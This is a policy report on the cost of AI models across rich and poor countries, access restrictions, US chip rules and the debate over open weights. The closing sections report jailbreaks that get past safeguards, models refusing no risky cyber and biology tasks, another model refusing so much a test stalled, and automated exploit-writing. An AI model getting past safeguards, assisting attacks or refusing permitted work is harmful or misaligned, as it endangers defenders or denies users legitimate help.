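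Microsoft's estimates of AI use are least reliable in the poorest places. They rely on activity data from over a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), and Microsoft adjusts for the devices it can't observe. The figures for people who have only a phone therefore depend on an assumption. The measure also counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as someone who works with an agent all day, and it doesn't distinguish cheap models from expensive ones.

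Data on single products show a much wider gap. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT. The World Bank puts the share at 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These figures are old and leave out rivals such as DeepSeek, so they overstate the gap in overall AI use.

Claude use also rises with income. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tends to have 0.7% higher use relative to its working-age population. Singapore's GDP per person is about 20 times Indonesia's, so this relationship predicts about 8 times as much use (20^0.7). In September 2025, Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would suggest and Indonesia 0.36 times, a 13-fold difference. Income therefore predicts much of this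 difference, but the correlation doesn't show that price keeps people in Indonesia from using Claude, because rich countries also have better internet connections and more office jobs.

The gap in AI use between US firms and firms in poorer countries is narrow for simple uses such as AI chatbots and wide for demanding ones. About a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States, according to the World Bank. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that 23% of formal firms in India and 43% in the United States use some form of AI, and that the gap is larger still for advanced applications.

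The survey of small firms covers only registered firms with at least five employees. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of all workers are self-employed, so the survey misses most of the people who could gain from cheap advice.

### What 100 tasks a month would cost

By Artificial Analysis' measurements, 100 long tasks a month would cost $14 with Muse Ember ($0.14 each) and $1,004 with Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort ($10.04 each). GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores only three points below Opus, would cost $127.

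The table compares these bills with average monthly GDP per person in Singapore, Indonesia and Pakistan. That figure is each country's 2025 GDP, as listed by the World Bank, divided by its approximate population (6.1 million, 285 million and 255 million) and then by 12. The last row shows the American price of Google's entry-level subscription.

| Monthly cost | Singapore ($8,250) | Indonesia ($420) | Pakistan ($130) |
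|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember, 100 tasks: $14 | 0.2% | 3% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 100 tasks: $127 | 1.5% | 30% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 100 tasks: $1,004 | 12% | 237% | 753% |
| Google subscription: $4.99 | 0.06% | 1.2% | 3.7% |

GDP per person overstates what most people can spend because it includes company profits and public spending, and a few high earners raise the average. Pakistan also isn't among the very poorest countries. In a country with half Pakistan's GDP per person, even Muse Ember's $14 would be about a fifth of GDP per person.

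With a cheap model, an individual in Pakistan can afford long tasks that would otherwise be out of reach, though they are still a serious expense. The expense is small for a firm or clinic that shares it among several staff. Sol is nearly the best model available, and a professional in Singapore can use it for 1.5% of an average income there, but the same work would cost almost all of an average income in Pakistan.

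Short questions cost much less. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered medical exam questions for $0.27 per thousand, so 100 a month would cost less than three cents. Some chatbots have free tiers, though these limit use and often exclude the best models. Subscriptions also have limits, and one priced at $4.99 is unlikely to cover 100 tasks that cost $10 each. In all three countries, anyone with a phone and an internet connection who mostly asks short questions can afford a capable model.

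### Barriers besides the model's price

The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people are offline, about 900 million of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. In 2024, 32% of the region's rural schools had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access. Among the region's 10-year-olds, 89% couldn't read and understand a simple text, so they couldn't use a written chatbot, however cheap.

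Even among internet users, ChatGPT adoption was about 36 times higher in rich countries than in the poorest, so being offline can't explain the gap. ChatGPT's price can't explain much of it either, since there is a free version. More likely causes are slow or expensive connections, basic phones, weak reading skills and a lack of useful answers in local languages. In developing countries, many adults who own a mobile phone don't have a smartphone.

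Paid plans also usually require a bank card, which many people in poor countries don't have, so even someone who could afford $14 a month may be unable to subscribe.

Skill matters both for starting to use AI and for getting good results. Firms that don't use AI mostly cite lack of knowledge and high costs, according to the World Bank. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often. Some of this difference is selection, because people who get poor results tend to give up. But if practice explains even part of it, early users keep an advantage over people who get the same model later.

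### Languages

In principle, small models should do worst in languages with little written text. In the capacity experiments, models stored facts less efficiently when those facts appeared only rarely in training, and most facts appear far less often in a language like Hausa than in English. Text in these languages can also cost more to process. If a model splits a page of Hausa into twice as many tokens as the same page in English, the Hausa page costs twice as much.

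Extra training on local data can offset a model's small size on a narrow task. According to the World Bank, smaller models adapted this way can beat large general ones at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. It also reports that regional models, such as Latin America's Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION, sometimes do better in local languages than the largest global models.

These results resemble the manifesto and contract studies, in which fine-tuning taught a model the conventions of a single job. They don't show that a small model can reason through a diagnosis in Hausa, which would require both medical knowledge and a good command of the language. The largest models are also getting better at rare languages, including the 13 official languages of Mali, so regional developers may not keep their lead.

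Local users also need more than a model that works in their language. An AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned what was normal in high-income countries, a problem that even perfect Hausa wouldn't have corrected.

### "Small AI" and its results

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, argues in the bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that poor countries can benefit from AI by adapting small, low-cost tools to local conditions, without large models or big data centres.

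"Small AI" is a broader category than small language models. It includes small models that run offline on a phone, tools that do a single job, and services that connect a basic phone to a large model in a data centre. Its successes are therefore evidence for cheap, well-designed services, but only sometimes for small models.

In Ghana, a service called Rori teaches mathematics by text message over weak networks. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning. It cost about $5 per pupil for at most about 35 hours of practice, or roughly 14 cents an hour. Regular extra practice may have contributed as much to the gain as the AI did, and a year of learning is a smaller gain where pupils normally learn little in a year.

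A randomised trial at 40 health facilities in Kenya tested PROMPTS, a chatbot for mothers. Mothers with access to it learned more about health and sought care more often for themselves and their children. This is stronger evidence than an exam score because the trial measured what people did with the answers. The trial doesn't show whether a frontier model would have helped them more.

Two other well-known examples aren't language models. Nuru diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf, works without an internet connection, and did better than agricultural advisers. Cough Against TB uses the sound of a cough to decide who needs a tuberculosis test, and it correctly flagged nine in ten people with tuberculosis. That rate means little without the number of healthy people it also flagged, because a tool that flagged everyone would catch every case.

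Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, for people who can't read or have no internet access. In data from Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, new callers typically asked about one or two topics. After five to ten calls, they asked about three to five. That suggests growing trust, but callers who found the service useless presumably stopped calling, which could also explain the increase.

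Careful tests like the Kenyan trial are rare. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Most claims about what cheap models do for poor patients therefore rest on test scores or numbers of users.

### Universities and public bodies

Some public institutions build their own models because no company sells what they need. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for the Māori language, which has hardly any commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, training data and code. Universities can study and change such a model in ways they can't with a rented one.

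Mozilla gives no measured results for either project, so the projects show who controls a model but not how well it works. Few countries can follow the Swiss approach. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank.

Governments in lower-income countries mostly use predictive AI, which estimates or classifies things rather than writing text. Kenya's courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators. This has helped reduce a backlog, but it doesn't show whether a cheap language model can analyse a case.

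An organisation with a large budget may still choose cheap models for part of its work. The *World Development Report* used GPT-5 mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model alongside several Claude Opus and Sonnet models for coding and labelling unstructured data. Its disclosure doesn't list which model did which job, but the evidence on routing supports using such a mixture.

### Whether cheap models equalise access

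Microsoft's figures show the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries widening even as model prices fell, which suggests that price is not the main barrier for poor countries. This is weak evidence, because the figures end in June, before the summer's largest price cuts, and many people already used free chatbots. Figures for the second half of 2026 will be more informative.

The argument that cheap models equalise access depends on the kind of work most people do with them. A patient who asks what a blood test means is no worse off because a banker has a better model. The answer to such a question only has to be good enough, and cheap models now meet that standard for a wide range of short tasks.

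But when people compete, their opponents' model matters too. Based on the two models' Elo ratings, Muse Ember's office work would beat Claude Sonnet 5.5's only about one time in six. If both models gained the same number of Elo points, Muse Ember, the cheaper one, would produce better work but still win about one time in six. Open models are also at a disadvantage in professional work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads the open model Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on one test of this work, which means Kimi K3 would win about 37% of comparisons.

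How much unequal access to expensive models matters depends on the kind of competition and on what help the poorer side had before. A tenant who used to face a landlord's lawyer alone may gain more from a cheap model than the landlord gains from an expensive one, which would make the dispute more even. In trading, the first firm to spot a mispriced share takes most of the profit, so an analysis that is nearly as good but arrives second may be worth nothing. Research falls between the two. The team with the best model may get the credit for a discovery, but everyone else can then use the result.

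Richer users also have a stronger reason to pay for the best model, even when they aren't competing with anyone. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort costs $9.90 more per task than Muse Ember. An American marketing manager earns about $80 an hour, according to Anthropic, so the upgrade pays for itself if it saves seven and a half minutes. Someone who works 160 hours a month and earns Pakistan's GDP per person would need it to save about 12 hours.

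Usage data loosely fit this reasoning. In Anthropic's figures, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. The users wrote 1.53 times as many messages, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in reply to each. The data describe tasks rather than people, so a student doing a manager's kind of work counts as a manager. There are also large exceptions. Tasks typical of pharmacists used about a twentieth as many tokens as those typical of statistical assistants, who earn about a third as much as pharmacists. The figures show only that people use more computing for more valuable work, not that richer users choose better models.

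The stronger objection to the equalising claim is that people can get very different value from the same model. In Kenya, an AI assistant advised small business owners over WhatsApp on stock, customers and marketing. It helped only the businesses that were already doing well, whose owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. In China, too, firms that were already highly productive, in regions with good infrastructure and finance, gained the most from AI. A lower price or a better model wouldn't by itself have given the struggling Kenyan owners the judgement to tell good advice from bad.

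## Access limits set by companies and governments

Even users with enough money and skill may not be able to get a frontier model. In 2026 AI companies gave some of their strongest models only to selected users. The US government restricted access to American models and to the chips that Chinese companies rent to build open-weight models.

### Models held back from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of a new model, Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. It limited access because Mythos was so good at finding security flaws in software, as the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) explains. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a public version with guardrails against risky uses such as cybersecurity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public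 version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). The company kept Mythos 5 for approved users and has since worked to reach more teams that defend computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

These limits hardly affect most analytical work. Fable's safety filter affected only about 4% of the output in Artificial Analysis' September test. The limits mainly hurt small organisations with systems to protect. For example, a technician at a rural hospital who wants to check its computers for flaws can't use the best model for the job unless Anthropic approves the hospital.

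Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in stages. Only selected users had access when Google announced the model on 28 October. The announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), describes it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. The cybersecurity abilities are the most likely reason Google limited access at first. Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers got access on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

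The public therefore waited 13 days for Gemini 4 Carbon and about two months for a limited version of Mythos. Both waits were shorter than the best downloadable model's lag behind the frontier, which was 93 days in early December.

A government can cut off access more abruptly. In June, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. The company had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, by September, but anyone who relied on the older models had to stop or switch in the meantime.

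### Country bans and terms of use

Some companies exclude whole countries. OpenAI blocked requests from China to its developer service in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to firms anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, so a Chinese-owned hospital in Singapore can't buy access to Claude.

Developers of closed models also generally forbid competitors to distil them. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking such terms to build Kimi K3. He alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable on a large scale and switched access methods to avoid detection, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If the accusation is true, Fable probably influenced only the last stages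 of training, because its public version came out about five weeks before Kimi K3.

Officials and reporters have also linked Chinese organisations other than Moonshot to the practice. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

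American companies have responded with technical safeguards against distillation, and these seem to be working. The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who blames the delay partly on better safeguards. In February, Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) had argued that distillation was becoming less important because models increasingly learn from their own attempts. Z.AI's delay suggests that learning from a stronger model still saves a lot of time, though this rests on one person's account.

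The ban also affects people with no connection to China, because distillation is one of the best ways to make a small model good at reasoning. A university in Nairobi that wants to train a small medical model on Claude's answers first has to work out whether the result would count as a competitor. It can avoid the problem by using an open-weight teacher with a permissive licence, so it benefits if Moonshot and Z.AI can keep releasing strong models.

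### The US rule on renting chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2026 it began to consider some sales case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. In May it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need a licence (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). Chinese companies could still legally rent chips that others owned abroad. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew attention to this loophole and that a US agency began to map the practice.

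A new rule closed much of the loophole on 19 November. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

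A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 H100 chips

A cluster of 760 H100s can serve a large model to many customers, but it is slow for training one. By the usual formula, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of full speed, the cluster would need nearly eight months for this run, not counting experiments or reinforcement learning.

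#### The effect on Moonshot and its users

In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The new rule also covers European data centres. In the week the rule was announced, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information (*China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, a Blackwell chip, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year.

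Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out. If each new model starts with the same lag and no other developer fills the gap, the best downloadable model would be roughly 8 months behind just before the next release on a six-month cycle, and roughly 14 months behind on a 12-month cycle.

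The effect will probably be smaller. Moonshot may get licences or stay below the limit by using several unconnected sites, and other developers would fill part of the gap. The American model Amazon Ergo, for example, is less than three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the shortage could help some users by leading to smaller models that need less memory. At 4 bits each, 750 billion parameters take up 375 GB, compared with 1,500 GB for 3 trillion.

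The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which the US considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt as long as somebody files monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Brazilian company that wants to host Kimi K3.1 Pro for local hospitals may therefore have trouble getting chips, while an American competitor in the same city would not. Brazilian hospitals could still use the model, but more of them would depend on an American host.

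Users outside China may benefit from the drop in Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell 7% from the end of October to late November, though one month's change could easily have other causes.

### What downloadable weights secure

A user with a copy of a model's weights doesn't have to worry about a sudden withdrawal like the one in June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists other benefits. These users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a specific task, and rely on a version that no provider can change. The benefits a user gets depend on where the model runs. The scores in the table are from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

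| | Closed service | Open weights, rented from a host | Open weights, own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | the provider | the host | nobody else |
| Who can withdraw the model | the provider | the host, but the user can switch hosts | nobody |
| Who controls adaptation | the provider | the host and the licence | the user, within the licence |
| Best score, early December 2026 | 65 | 46 | 20 on one consumer card |

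A clinic that can afford only one consumer card must use a much weaker model to get full privacy. A large hospital can get both privacy and a score of 46, but only if it buys the data-centre hardware that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs.

Keeping access to the same model matters most to people who need the same result every time. A university that has saved an open model's weights can rerun an analysis on them years later, which is impossible once a company retires a closed model. Lambert notes that many businesses set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. These businesses can fall behind as better models come out.

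Lambert also expects countries to turn to open models as the only way to get started with "sovereign AI", meaning AI under national control. Open weights let a country use a model without relying on any one host, but it still depends on the developer for new models. Moonshot can't take back Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it can decide not to publish its next model. Meta's Llama models were once the leading open-weight models, but its strongest models are now closed.

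If some developers stop releasing open models, few others could replace them. In February Lambert wrote that the open models people had discussed over the previous year all came from China, and that only the most successful models get used. Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab have since released American alternatives, but the best open-weight model is still Chinese. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that China's AI rules focus on political content and social stability. A Chinese model may therefore avoid or slant answers about Chinese politics, which matters more to a political scientist than to a doctor.

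Licences also restrict users. Under Kimi K3's licence, firms that sell access to the model need Moonshot's agreement above a revenue threshold, so Moonshot keeps some control over the large hosts that most users depend on.

### The dispute over releasing weights

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, ban users and fix weak safeguards. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't recall them, and anyone can remove the safeguards from their own copy. Much of the dispute over open weights is about cybersecurity, where researchers have measured how far open models trail closed ones.

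AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because there were fewer tests. In 2025, open-weight models had lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

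Other estimates of the lag are similar. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be five to seven months behind. Half a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2026. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

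AISI regards the lag between closed models and downloadable ones as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability. Restricted releases give this head start mainly to approved organisations. A small hospital benefits indirectly if its software suppliers are among them, but it can't use the best model to check its own systems during that time.

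The head start is also less useful if updates reach users slowly. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

#### Restriction or openness

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, argues that developers shouldn't publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's risky tasks in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test.

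Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that defenders need open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Who is right depends largely on the defender. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model quickly, so openness probably helps it. A rural clinic has to wait for its suppliers' updates, and the Firefox result supports Papadatos's point about how dangerous that wait can be. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and Anthropic has one in closed models.

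Keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse either. Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (inputs that reliably get past a model's safeguards) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Nigerian militant group Boko Haram uses mostly closed models to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Closed models still have an advantage over open weights because companies can fix jailbreaks and ban such users, but only once they notice the misuse.

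#### Proposals in between

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but suggested safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. Existing arrangements fall well short of that. The White House's voluntary scheme reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones. Voluntary testing also depends on the developer's cooperation. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time, when it tested Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

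Developers of open-weight models could also release them in stages. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, and outside testers could use such a gap to look for dangerous abilities. This would help only if the developer were willing to withhold the weights after a bad result. Limiting access to approved users, as with Mythos, is harder with open weights because any approved user could share a copy.

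Developers can also add safeguards outside the model. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules. It could help an honest host or school, but an attacker would not install it. AISI thinks combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access could reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety.

Restrictions could also apply only to models that test above a set level of dangerous ability. Clinics could then keep the small models they can run, which are much weaker than the best open-weight models. But small models are improving quickly. If the densing law held for cybersecurity, a model that runs on a good gaming graphics card could match a current trillion-parameter model in about 17 months.
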